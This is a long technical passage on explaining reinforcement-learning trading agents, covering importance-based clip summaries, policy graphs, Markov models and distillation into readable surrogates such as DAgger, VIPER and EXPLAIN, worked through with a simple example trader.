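A state is important if the worst action there would earn much less than the best one. The program simulates the agent and calculates the importance, I(s), of each state the agent reaches. Once the summary is full, a new state replaces the least important one if it is more important. The summary also includes some of each chosen state's neighbours to provide context.

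A plain HIGHLIGHTS summary can fill up with near-copies of the same situation. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state scores higher. The user has to choose the number and length of the clips and, for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, what counts as similar.

The table gives the importance of each of the example trader's twenty states. The trader has two possible actions in each state, and today's choice affects only today's profit, so a state's importance is the difference between the two actions' profits.

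| Signal | Importance when flat | Importance when long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 2.5 (sells) |
| 2 | 5.5 | 1.5 (sells) |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 (sells) |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 (buys) | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1.5 (buys) | 5.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 (buys) | 6.5 |

The trader does nothing in each of the eight highest-scoring states. Its trades at the thresholds, buying on an 8 and selling on a 3, score lowest in the table. At a threshold, an agent is nearly indifferent between two actions, and importance measures the difference between them. A summary that selects states by importance therefore tends to omit the ones that reveal the agent's rule.

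HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would probably add the purchase on a 10 and the sale on a 1, but it would still tend to miss the thresholds, because a similar state slightly further from the threshold always scores higher. Including the neighbouring days helps a little, since a five-day clip centred on one of the top eight states has a 76% chance of containing at least one trade. But to locate the buying threshold, a viewer would have to see the trader buy on an 8 and stay flat on a 7.

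*I Don't Think So* (2021) warns that agents of very different ability can have similar HIGHLIGHTS summaries if they act alike in the important states. For example, the trader that ignores costs and is long on signals of 6 or more has the same twenty importance scores as those in the table, and it acts like the example trader in all of the top eight states. The two differ only when they are flat on a 6 or 7, or long on a 4 or 5, where a wrong choice costs just 0.5 or 1.5. Importance measures the cost of a single mistake, regardless of how often the agent makes it. But each of these states occurs on 5% of days, so together the mistakes cost 0.20 a day, which is the whole difference between earning 0.45 and earning 0.25.

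*I Don't Think So* proposes comparing agents by summarising the states in which they disagree. Here, that would pick out exactly the four states that matter. A firm that has retrained an agent could use the same approach to see what changed.

### When importance is the right ranking

The ranking works well for finding where a mistake would be most expensive. If the example trader bought by accident on a signal of 1, it would lose 6.5 compared with staying flat, or more than fourteen days' average profit. A risk manager who can require human approval in only a few situations should start with the ones where a mistake would lose the most. Milani and colleagues note more generally that importance scores pick out extreme behaviour, which is useful when the stakes are high.

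In training, for example, the execution agent receives a penalty of 1 for every share it has not bought by the deadline, about a hundred times its average cost per share. It fell short in only 9 of 20,000 test episodes (0.045%). These nine would go unnoticed in an average over all episodes, but a ranking by importance should put their final moments near the top.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) presents a related method for people who supervise robots. A state is critical if the value of the best action exceeds the average value of all actions by more than a chosen amount. With two actions, this difference is half the HIGHLIGHTS score, so it ranks the example trader's states in the same order.

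They also propose calling a state critical if the policy's action probabilities have low entropy, meaning that the agent nearly always chooses the same action. This definition needs only those probabilities, but it would be useless for the example trader, which never randomises, because all twenty states would count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore train their agents with a bonus for acting randomly, so that the agents act decisively only where the choice of action matters. With a bonus of weight 1, the example trader would buy on an 8 only 62% of the time, but would stay flat on a 1 more than 99% of the time. In practice, they found action values more reliable, because an agent can exploit quirks of its environment to collect the bonus.

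Their method is most useful when a person compares the agent's list of critical states with one the person has made. If the agent takes a wrong action in a state on its list, the person can refuse to deploy it. If the agent's list omits a state the person considers critical, the agent has not learned that the state matters, and the person should be ready to take over there. The person's list is essential because both importance scores depend on the agent's own value estimates, so an agent that wrongly rates a dangerous state as harmless will give it a low score.

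*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests several criteria for choosing clips, separately and in combination. It uses 21-step clips from a video game and compares them with one unbroken sequence of up to 80 steps. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) summarise how a team of agents completes its tasks with a diagram showing which tasks came before others. To show typical behaviour, they suggest simulating many episodes and reporting the most frequent diagram. For a trading agent, a typical day, the longest holding period and the worst loss would be more informative than three clips chosen by importance.

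Moret and Lillo (2026), in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, show how a single episode can help explain a trading agent. Their market maker learned in a simulated market where buy and sell orders were equally likely. In the episode they present, orders arrive in long runs of mostly buying or mostly selling, and the agent loses money as it repeatedly reaches its limit of eight units long or short. This makes the cause of the losses visible. They then ran 100 episodes for each of five average run lengths, from 15 to 240 orders. Average profit fell as the runs became longer, which shows that the losses were not a one-off.

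### Graphs of grouped states

A policy graph keeps the order of events and uses the whole sample. Each node is a group of states, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another at the next step.

The smallest useful graph of the example trader has two nodes, flat and long. Each day the trader has a 0.3 chance of switching and a 0.7 chance of staying. A position therefore lasts exactly n days with probability 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.3, and 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 days on average. The graph gives the exact distribution of holding periods, which the risk manager asked about, but it leaves out the rule linking signals to trades. The reversed trader, which buys on low signals and sells on high ones, has the same graph even though it loses money.

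Topin and Veloso introduced a method that forms more informative groups automatically and calls the result an Abstract Policy Graph. It needs the policy, an estimate of the value of each state, and a record of steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The algorithm discards any step in which the current policy would have acted differently, and sorts the rest by action. It then splits these groups using features with yes-or-no answers, such as "is the signal at least 8?". The importance of a feature f within a group is

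I_f = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀p₁)

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states with the answers no and yes, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states with each answer. The algorithm finds the feature and group with the largest importance, ignoring the sign, splits that group in two, and repeats until no importance exceeds a limit ε. The probability on each arrow is the share of steps from one group that lead to the other. Because every split is a yes-or-no question, each group comes with a description in terms of the inputs.

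Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented production task. As the task grew from 32 states to about a billion, the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of features. When outcomes were partly random, the graph's predictions of the agent's actions became gradually less accurate the further ahead they went. The errors arise because the graph treats the next group as depending only on the current group, but the next group may also depend on which state within the current group the agent is in.

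This can be a serious problem for a trader. We use three features of the example trader: whether it starts the day long, whether the signal is at least 4, and whether the signal is at least 8. As Topin and Veloso recommend, we set ε to the smallest gap between the trader's two action values, which is 0.5. Purchases and sales form two groups that need no splitting. The third group contains the 14 states in which the trader keeps its position. Its most important feature is whether the signal is at least 8, with an importance of 1.44, so the algorithm splits off the states in which the trader is long and the signal is high.

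The remaining states are flat on signals from 1 to 7 and long on signals from 4 to 7. The two sets have the same average value because the long trader's expected profits of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 cancel out. The importance of the position is therefore zero, and the algorithm stops with flat and long states in the same group.

The resulting graph gets the sequence of trades wrong. After buying, the trader must sell before it can buy again, so the true chance that it buys two days after a purchase is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The graph gives 17% because it lets the trader move from a purchase to the mixed group and then straight to another purchase.

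Topin and Veloso chose value as the criterion because most learning algorithms already estimate it, and they note that other measures would work. For the example trader, relabelling the actions as "end the day long" and "end the day flat" is enough, because each group then contains only states that lead to the same position tomorrow. For any agent that carries a position, it is safer to split the groups by position first.

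Bewley and Lawry's TripleTree groups states by three criteria together: the agent's action, the rewards that follow, and how the state changes by the next step. It is a decision tree, which splits the data repeatedly by asking whether one input is above or below some number. Each candidate split gets a score:

score = θ₁ × (reduction in action variation) + θ₂ × (reduction in value variation) + θ₃ × (reduction in variation of the changes)

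The algorithm divides each reduction by the variation in the whole data set to make the three comparable, and the user sets the weights θ. If the user puts all the weight on the first criterion, the tree describes only the policy.

For each final group, the tree also records how long the agent stays and where it goes next, counting an unbroken stay as one visit.

In their largest test, Bewley and Lawry applied this to an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, using 100,000 recorded steps and a tree with 450 groups. The agent had the best score in a public collection, but maps drawn from the tree showed that it took a wider path when landing from the right than from the left and sometimes missed the landing zone. The tree was too large to read as a single rule, but it was useful for drawing maps and answering specific questions.

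Trading agents can be lopsided too. In one of Cheridito and Weiss's markets, the two-lot market maker often uses the second-best price for buying but hardly ever for selling, although buying and selling are symmetric in the simulation. Its average inventory nevertheless stays close to zero.

### Five investment agents as Markov models

In a simpler kind of policy graph, a person chooses the bins, and a program counts how often the agent moves between them and what it does in each. *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models* (Maree and Omlin, 2022) explains five investment agents this way.

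Each of the five agents represents a personality trait, such as conscientiousness or openness. Every month it divides a customer's money among savings, property funds, shares, extra mortgage payments and luxury goods, and it never sells anything. The agents learn to maximise monthly returns, but an extra term in training penalises each one for deviating from a preferred mix of investments. Their inputs are two common indicators of market trends and the maturity of the portfolio, which rises steadily from 0 in January 1994 to 1 in December 2021.

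Maree and Omlin divided one indicator into three bins, the other into two, and maturity into 28, one for each year. This gives 3 × 2 × 28 = 168 possible states, of which only 102 occurred. For each agent, they estimated the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and the probability of each action in each state. They report that these models, given only the first state, reproduce the agents' investments with high fidelity. They support this with two side-by-side charts but give no numerical score.

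After varying the number and size of the bins, they concluded that maturity matters most and market conditions matter much less. They see this as a reason to trust the agents in unfamiliar markets. The data cannot support that conclusion, because each level of maturity occurs in only one calendar year. For example, the bin for the portfolio's fifteenth year contains only data from 2008. A model that memorised what the agent did in each year would look accurate, and maturity would appear to matter most even if the agent was reacting to that year's markets.

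The agents may well have learned to reduce risk as a portfolio matures. A direct check would be to keep the maturity fixed, feed a policy the market indicators from other years, and see whether its investments change.

### Conditions that the sample does not contain

A data sample may not contain every state, as with the 66 that never occurred in the investment data. A market condition that occurs on average once in a thousand trading days has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand trading days, or about four years. HIGHLIGHTS cannot select a state that the agent never reached, and a policy graph built from the sample will have no node for it.

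A missing arrow is also ambiguous. TripleTree can search for the most likely route between two groups of states, and Bewley and Lawry note that finding no route suggests that the agent cannot get from one to the other. With market data, a missing route may only mean that the sample was too short.

A developer can easily fill part of the gap by giving the policy a state that has never occurred and recording its order. An action table can then include a crash that isn't in the data. The order may be poor because training didn't prepare the agent for that state, but a risk manager needs to know this. The arrows in a policy graph also depend on how other traders react, so filling them in requires a simulator that includes the rare condition.

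A summary of an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on the market conditions it covers, as Moret and Lillo's market maker shows. The agent earns a profit on average as long as buyers send between about 40% and 60% of the market orders. A table made in the balanced market where it learned would describe a profitable trader that controls its inventory. The failure appears only when the simulation includes long runs in which the buyers' share can be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Such scenarios should have their own summary, separate from that of normal trading, because a few bad episodes would barely affect a combined average.

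### Agents with memory

All these methods group states by what the agent sees. Some agents also keep an internal memory from one step to the next, often using a recurrent neural network, which feeds some of its output back in at the next step. Such an agent can act differently on two occasions that look identical to an observer.

The example trader could instead receive only the signal and have to remember its own position. An observer who grouped its decisions by signal would then see it buy on half of the days with an 8 and do nothing on the other half. The trader would seem to choose at random, although it would be following the same fixed rule as before.

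Adding recent history to the groups can recover much of the missing information. The trader's position depends on the last signal outside the range from 4 to 7, so the three previous signals are enough to determine it on 94% of days. But the number of groups grows quickly with each added signal, and today's signal and the previous three already make 10,000 combinations.

Summarising the policy is easier if the developer turns the relevant history into an input. Moret and Lillo's first agent sees the prices, the queues of orders and its own inventory, but it cannot tell from these whether the market is in a run of buying or selling. They gave a second agent running estimates of the share of buy orders and of how long the current run has lasted, along with a measure of how exposed its own offers are. They trained this agent on markets with such runs, and it made a profit on average in those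 markets. Its estimates have a clear meaning, so a table or graph can sort states into bins by their values.

A recurrent network's memory has no such labels. Bewley and Lawry point to work by Koul, Fern and Greydanus, who approximate a recurrent policy with a finite state machine, a graph whose nodes stand for a limited number of memory states. Someone still has to work out what each node means by looking at what the agent saw before reaching it.

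## Distilling the policy into a rule that can be read

*Distillation* means fitting a simpler policy, called the *surrogate*, to imitate the agent, so that a person can read all of it. Unlike tables, episodes and graphs, which only describe the agent's trades, the surrogate gives an action in every state, so a developer can compare it with the agent state by state or let it trade by itself.

### The procedure

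The developer records the states the agent meets and the action it takes in each, and then chooses a readable form for the surrogate. A linear rule multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. In a decision tree, each series of questions ends in a *leaf*, which gives the action. The surrogate can also be a short program or a formula found by symbolic regression, which searches through combinations of arithmetic operations. The next section gives an example of symbolic regression applied to an option hedger. Once the form is chosen, a fitting algorithm looks for the weights or questions that best reproduce the recorded actions. The first result is usually larger than necessary, so the developer prunes it before reading it.

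For the example trader, the data consist of just twenty states. CART, a standard algorithm for growing trees, always adds the question that best separates the actions at that point. If the recorded action is the position in which the trader ends the day, CART needs three questions:

1. Is the signal 8 or more? If yes, end the day long.
2. If not, is the trader flat? If yes, stay flat.
3. If not, is the signal 4 or more? If yes, stay long, and if no, sell.

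This tree reproduces the trader's decision in all twenty states. Two questions would not be enough, because they allow only three leaves, and "long" and "flat" need two leaves each.

A linear rule is also exact. Let p be 1 if the trader starts the day long and 0 if it starts flat. The trader ends the day long if

x + 4p ≥ 8

Under the rule, already holding a long position has the same effect as adding four points to the signal, or twice the cost of a trade. A flat trader buys only when it expects a gain of more than 2, and a long trader sells only when it expects a loss of more than 2.

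No rule that uses the signal alone can reproduce the trader. On signals from 4 to 7, it ends the day long if it started long and flat if it started flat, so a signal-only rule must be wrong in at least four of the twenty states. The instruction "buy on 8 or more, sell on 3 or less, otherwise do nothing" mentions only the signal, but it still uses the position, which is stored in the account. Whoever carries it out has to know whether there is anything to sell, and "do nothing" leaves a different position in place depending on what the trader already holds. If a developer's records leave out the position, more data or a larger tree will not make the surrogate right.

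How the developer records actions also affects the size of the tree. With "buy", "sell" and "keep" as the actions, three questions are still enough, but CART uses four because it chooses each question without looking ahead.

### Copying recorded decisions

The simplest way to fit a surrogate is *behavioural cloning*, which treats each recorded action as the right answer for its state and looks for the rule that matches the most recorded actions. It needs only a log of states and actions, so an outsider who cannot run the agent can use it.

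The log, however, contains only the states that the agent's own trades led to. Suppose the example trader's account allows it to hold any number of units, although it never holds more than one. A developer fits a tree that is too small and gets a surrogate that buys a unit whenever the signal is 8 or more and sells one, if it has any, whenever the signal is 3 or less. The surrogate's action differs from the trader's on only 15% of the recorded days, when the trader already holds a unit and the signal is high. When the surrogate trades by itself, it buys a second unit on such a day. The log has no examples of a trader with two units, and nothing in the rule stops the surrogate from buying a third. After 250 trading days, it holds about nine units on average.

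*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a surrogate can perform than the original policy. If the surrogate makes a mistake with probability ε in the states the original visits, and each of T steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1, its total penalty can exceed the original's by as much as T²ε. The first mistake can come at any step, and in the worst case the surrogate never recovers and is penalised at every remaining step. With 250 steps and a 0.1% chance of a mistake, the limit is 62.5, compared with 0.25 if mistakes had no after-effects.

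More recent theory gives cloning better guarantees, but mostly in cases that don't apply to readable surrogates. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a surrogate more heavily the less probability it gave to the recorded action. It proves that if the original policy never randomises and uses the same rule at every step, the loss of return grows in proportion to T, not T². The main results assume that the surrogate's form can represent the original policy exactly. This is true of a three-question tree cloning the example trader, but seldom of a small tree cloning a neural network. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) examines the case where the form is too simple to represent the original. In that case, the gap between the cloned policy and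 the best one the form allows can again widen as the number of steps grows.

### Asking the agent about new states

Ross and colleagues proposed the DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) algorithm to deal with this problem. It runs a cloned surrogate and records the states the surrogate reaches. The original agent then gives the action it would have taken in each state. DAgger adds these states and actions to the data, fits a new surrogate to everything collected so far, and repeats the process. At the end, it returns the surrogate that does best in a test.

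In the example, the first round produces many days on which the signal is high and the surrogate already holds at least one unit. On those days, the original would keep the position. As these cases accumulate, a tree that doesn't split on the position makes more errors, so the fitting algorithm becomes more likely to include that split.

DAgger guarantees that the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the error on all the collected states and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the original takes over immediately afterwards. For the example trader, u is 6.5, the cost of buying on a signal of 1. For an agent that must finish buying by a deadline, u can be much larger, since a late mistake may leave it no time to catch up. If u grows in proportion to T, the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

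The method requires access to the agent itself, so a supervisor who has only a trading log cannot use it. It also requires a market in which the surrogate can trade. If its orders are too small to move prices, the developer can replay historical prices and recalculate only the position. For larger orders, the developer needs a simulator.

The agent's outputs may also be poor in states it would never reach. A network that has never held more than one unit has had no chance to learn what to do with nine. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* that such states can still change the tree's structure. The surrogate then becomes safer to run, but part of it describes situations unrelated to the agent's actual trading.

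### Weighting states by what a mistake costs

DAgger treats all mistakes as equally important. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this in an algorithm called VIPER. It collects data in rounds, as DAgger does, but gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

VIPER weights each state by how much the agent would lose by taking the worst action there. It then samples states from the collected data in proportion to their weights and uses CART to fit a decision tree to the sample. For an agent that always takes its best action, the weight equals the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips.

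Suppose the example trader's surrogate can use only one test, whether the signal is at least k, and ends the day long if it is. Thresholds from 4 to 8 each get four of the twenty states wrong, so they tie on the number of mistakes. The total weights of the wrong states are 8, 5, 4, 5 and 8 respectively, so weighting the mistakes selects a threshold of 6. This is the rule a trader that ignores costs would follow, and it is the most profitable of the five.

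Weighting can make trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that plays the video game Pong, using seven numbers describing the ball and paddle. VIPER's smallest tree with a perfect score of 21 had 769 nodes (questions and leaves together), while DAgger's had 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459. Few people could read even the 127-node tree as a single rule, and VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible performance for their size.

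VIPER needs everything that DAgger needs, plus the agent's action values. For learning algorithms that do not produce these values, such as PPO, VIPER uses the logarithms of the agent's action probabilities instead. The weight then depends on how unlikely the agent is to take its least likely action, which may have little to do with how much money that action would lose.

### A profitable surrogate can be a false explanation

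Bastani and colleagues illustrate the benefit of weighting with an agent that starts in the middle of a row of states. The best policy is to go left and turn off just before the end, which earns a reward of T. A surrogate that always goes left differs from this policy in only one state, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. One that always goes right differs in almost every state but earns only slightly less than T at the other end, and it has the lower loss under VIPER's measure.

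That choice is right for someone who wants to use the surrogate in place of the agent, but it is badly wrong as an explanation, because a reader would conclude that an agent which goes left goes right. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that existing methods in general have this problem because they pursue reward at the expense of consistency with the original agent. They report that an existing method's success rate fell to about 40% on one task in the strategy game StarCraft II. To fix this, they subtract a penalty from the reward when the surrogate's action probabilities differ from the agent's.

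The same caution applies to anything a developer proves about a surrogate. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong. It played perfectly in 50 test games, but an automated search through all possible starting positions found one from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. They repaired the tree by adding one question at the top. Such a complete check is a major advantage of a readable policy. But the original network did not fail from that starting position, so the flaw was in the tree. Similarly, a proof that a surrogate never exceeds a position limit protects a trading firm only if the surrogate places the orders.

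### EXPLAIN: advantage and imitation together

Dispoto and colleagues set out to take the cost of mistakes into account without having to question the agent repeatedly. Their algorithm, EXPLAIN, is based on a lower bound on how well a surrogate will perform. Let J_E be the original's expected discounted return and J_I the surrogate's. The bound, which Dispoto and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Pirotta and others on safe policy improvement, is

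J_I − J_E ≥ Σₛ d_E(s) Σₐ π_I(a|s) A_E(s, a) − γ / (2(1 − γ)³) × D²

Here d_E(s) is how often the original visits state s, π_I(a|s) is the probability that the surrogate takes action a there, and A_E is the original's advantage. D is the largest difference between the two policies in any state.

The first term on the right-hand side, the advantage term, is the average advantage of the surrogate's actions in the states the original visits. It is zero for an exact copy and negative for a surrogate that replaces good actions with worse ones. The second term, the imitation term, is needed because the surrogate may visit different states from the original.

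The variant of the example trader that sells only on a signal of 1 shows why the second term is necessary. When it is long and the signal is 2 or 3, it keeps a position the original would sell, which costs it 1.5 or 0.5. Under the original policy, each of these states occurs on 5% of days, so the advantage term alone gives a loss of 0.10 a day. But the variant is long more often, so each state occurs on 7.5% of its days and the true loss is 0.15 a day.

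The imitation term has to be very large to cover every possible gap of this kind. At a discount factor of 0.99, its constant is 0.99 / (2 × 0.01³) = 495,000. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. But if the two policies always choose different actions in even one state, D is at least 1, and the bound allows the surrogate's return to be 495,000 lower than the original's. For the imitation term to fall below 100, every action probability would have to match to within about 0.014 in every state. A short readable rule will rarely match a neural network that closely, so in practice the bound gives a reason to combine the two terms but does not usefully limit the loss in return.

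#### The update step

EXPLAIN's surrogate is a softmax regression, which gives each action a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs and then converts the scores into probabilities. The algorithm records a set of trajectories once, along with the original's action values in each state. It then repeatedly adjusts the weights θ:

θ ← θ + λ(∇A − η∇L)

A is the advantage term, λ is the step size, and ∇ gives the direction in which a small change in the weights raises a quantity fastest. L is the sum of the squared differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Dispoto and colleagues use it in place of D² so that the surrogate imitates the original in every state, not just the worst one. The ∇A part makes actions with a high advantage more likely. The ∇L part pulls all probabilities towards the original's, even where the choice of action matters little.

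The penalty weight η controls how strongly training favours copying the original policy. If η is very large, EXPLAIN is close to behavioural cloning. If it is zero, training does not favour copying the original's choices between equally good actions. Taken literally, the bound would require an η of 495,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, but Dispoto and colleagues set it to 0.01 in their main test outside finance.

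In that test, an agent keeps a pendulum upright by choosing among 100 numbered actions, many of which have nearly the same effect. Cloning penalizes a different number even if the resulting force is the same, while the advantages show that the choice doesn't matter. With 3, 5 or 10 recorded episodes, using both terms gave a higher and steadier score than cloning alone. In a second task, where a car has to build up speed to leave a valley, small errors do little harm and cloning was enough.

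Li and colleagues had already combined advantages with an imitation penalty for decision trees in 2021, and their results show why a small surrogate needs both. On a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 200, a seven-node tree scored 112.5 when fitted to the advantages alone, 167.8 when cloned, and 194.0 when fitted with both terms. With 31 nodes, a tree fitted to the advantages alone scored 199.2. They explain that fitting the same data by advantage takes a larger tree, so a small one drifts away from the recorded states. In Pong, their method performed about as well as VIPER, but the mix of states it visited was much closer to the original policy's, at a distance of 0.087 compared with 0.345 for VIPER.

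The table lists what each method needs from the original agent and from the market.

| Method | Recorded states and actions | Agent's answers in new states | A market for the surrogate to trade in | Agent's action values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Yes | No | No | No |
| DAgger | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| VIPER | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, or its action probabilities |
| EXPLAIN | Yes | No | No | Yes, and its action probabilities |

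### The order-book experiment

Dispoto and colleagues then applied EXPLAIN to their order-book agent. The agent learned by *fitted Q-iteration*, which estimates action values in rounds. The first round predicts each action's immediate reward. Each later round adds the discounted value of the best next action, as estimated in the previous round. The predictions come from XGBoost, which builds many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Each of the three actions (long, flat and short) has its own XGBoost model.

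XGBoost also reports how important each input is, but this revealed little, because most of the inputs had high importance. The weights of the softmax regression were much clearer. Two inputs stood out: the number of units that traders offer to buy at the best buying price (the best-bid size) and the number they offer to sell at the best selling price (the best-ask size). The weights of these inputs were similar in size and opposite in sign, which gives a simple rule:

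- go long if the best-bid size exceeds the best-ask size
- go short if the best-ask size exceeds the best-bid size

This *imbalance rule* makes economic sense, since a long queue of buyers suggests that the price is about to rise. Dispoto and colleagues compare the surrogate with the agent by profit, not by how often the two choose the same action, and consider the surrogate's profit satisfactory.

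The linear form happened to suit this agent. If both sizes ranged from 1 to 10, a tree would need 18 questions to express the same comparison, because each question can test only one input. A reader might well miss the rule in such a tree. A developer who suspects that the agent compares two inputs can add their difference as a new input, so that the tree needs only one question to compare them.

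The experiment hardly tests whether EXPLAIN can explain sequential behaviour. Because trades cost nothing, today's action does not affect tomorrow's choices, and the agent learned from the first round alone. The action values are therefore just forecasts of the next price change, multiplied by 1, 0 or −1. This is equivalent to a discount factor of zero, which makes the imitation term's constant zero as well. The advantage term then gives the exact difference in return.

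In such a task, a mistake costs the surrogate one step's profit but does not lead it into unfamiliar states, so the main weakness of behavioural cloning cannot appear. The experiment does show that EXPLAIN can find a simple forecasting rule among many inputs, which is useful in itself.

A harder test would charge the agent for changing position, include the position among its inputs and train it for several rounds. A good surrogate should then give weight to the position, as the rule x + 4p ≥ 8 does. If that weight were near zero, the developer would need to check whether the agent had failed to learn about costs or the surrogate had failed to copy what the agent learned.

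### Pruning: size against reward

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) studied how far a distilled tree can shrink before it stops working. They distilled neural networks for standard control tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, pruned the trees in steps, and ran the pruned versions to measure their reward.

They compared three ways of pruning. One limits the number of questions on any route through the tree. Another removes questions from groups of states in which nearly all the actions are the same. The third, which did best on most tasks, counts how often the tree uses each node and removes the least used ones in batches. If the average reward falls too far, it restores the batch and tries removing smaller parts of it. After each step, the program merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which shrinks the tree without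 changing its behaviour.

The table shows some of the results of the third method for landing a simulated spacecraft.

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the original network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves had a higher average reward than the one with 116, so a developer who stopped pruning at the first large drop in reward would have missed a smaller, better tree. Rewards varied around these averages by about 90 to 165 points, so small differences between rows mean little.

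On other tasks, even the unpruned trees were poor substitutes. For two simulated walking and running robots, they earned only about half the networks' reward. In another version of the landing task, the tree scored 233 and the network only 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had learned quirks of its training that the simpler tree left out. If so, the tree scored higher because it omitted faults that an explanation of the network should reveal.

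Pruning by use is risky for trading agents because the least used branches are often the ones for rare market conditions. Suppose one branch saves 20 on one day in a thousand, which adds 0.02 to the average daily profit. If the trader earns 0.45 a day, a tolerance of 5% would allow the program to remove that branch. If the test data contain no such day, removing it would not change the measured profit. A developer can guard against this by adding crash scenarios to the test and setting a separate limit on the losses in them.

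Ringer and Tokic measure a tree's readability by its number of leaves, but acknowledge that this measure is incomplete. A larger tree that splits on familiar quantities may be easier to follow than a smaller one that splits on obscure ones. They did not test the trees on human readers.

### Training a readable policy directly

If a tree performs well enough, a firm may not need the neural network. It can train the tree directly by reinforcement learning and let it trade, so that the policy is its own explanation. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) gives a reason to prefer this approach, which is that a distilled tree performs poorly when it cannot approximate the original policy well. Direct training can instead search for the best strategy that is simple enough for a tree to carry out.

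Training a tree is difficult because small changes to its questions can cause sudden changes in its actions, while most learning algorithms rely on gradual adjustment. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) avoids this problem with an algorithm called DTPO. It begins with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, the tree acts for about 10,000 steps, and a neural network, used only during training, helps to estimate the advantages of its actions. DTPO calculates how the action probabilities should change, fits a completely new tree to the improved probabilities, and keeps that tree if it does better on the training measure. Finally, it makes each leaf always choose its most likely action.

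Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, using three training runs per method and allowing each tree at most 16 leaves. VIPER had the higher average score on ten tasks and DTPO on seven. The results depended heavily on the network that VIPER copied. In a navigation task, that network scored 0 and so did VIPER's tree, while DTPO scored 49.3, close to the 53.2 of a network trained with PPO. The task most like trading was managing a shop's stock, where each order affects what the shop has to sell later. VIPER scored 9,659 on this task, DTPO 8,606 and the best network 10,153, so both methods lost some performance by using a readable tree.

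In *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution*, Vyetrenko and Xu (2019) trained an order-execution policy without a neural network. Its inputs are the amount still to trade and measures of the order book, such as the gap between the best buying and selling prices. At each step, the agent either trades immediately at the available price or places an order and waits for a better one. Vyetrenko and Xu divided each input into a few ranges and learned the best action for every combination. They give an example with 2, 2, 3 and 4 ranges, which makes 48 combinations. They then converted the resulting table into a tree, which represents the learned policy exactly because the conversion only rewrites the table.

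Vyetrenko and Xu's learning algorithm has a caution setting, β. The algorithm multiplies better-than-expected results by 1 − β and worse-than-expected ones by 1 + β. At β = 0 the agent always waited, which had the lowest average cost but the most variable one, and at β = 1 it always traded immediately. At an intermediate setting, the tree's costs were 32% lower than those of an existing strategy that did not use reinforcement learning, but their standard deviation was 27% higher. Vyetrenko and Xu left a comparison with neural networks for later, so the result does not show how much performance they gave up by using a readable tree. The published tree also has letters in place of its input names and threshold values, so outsiders can see its shape but cannot read the rule.

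Training a tree directly suits a firm that has not yet decided what to deploy, but it cannot explain an agent that is already trading, because the new tree may earn the same profit with a different strategy. A supervisor who asks about that agent's past orders needs a surrogate fitted to the agent's decisions and evidence that the surrogate behaves like the agent.

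## A worked case: what an option-hedging agent learned

Zernikov's option-hedging study can serve as a model for explaining other trading agents because it supplies both a surrogate and evidence of how the surrogate behaves. Zernikov compared the agent with a standard rule, looked for an economic reason for the difference, and found the years in which it did harm. Finally, Zernikov reduced the network to a short formula and used the formula to trade.

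### The option, the hedge and the agent

A call option lets its owner buy the asset at a fixed price, called the *strike*. The call's *delta* is how much its price changes when the asset's price rises by 1, so the owner of a call with a delta of 0.5 can offset small moves in the asset's price by selling half a unit of the asset short.

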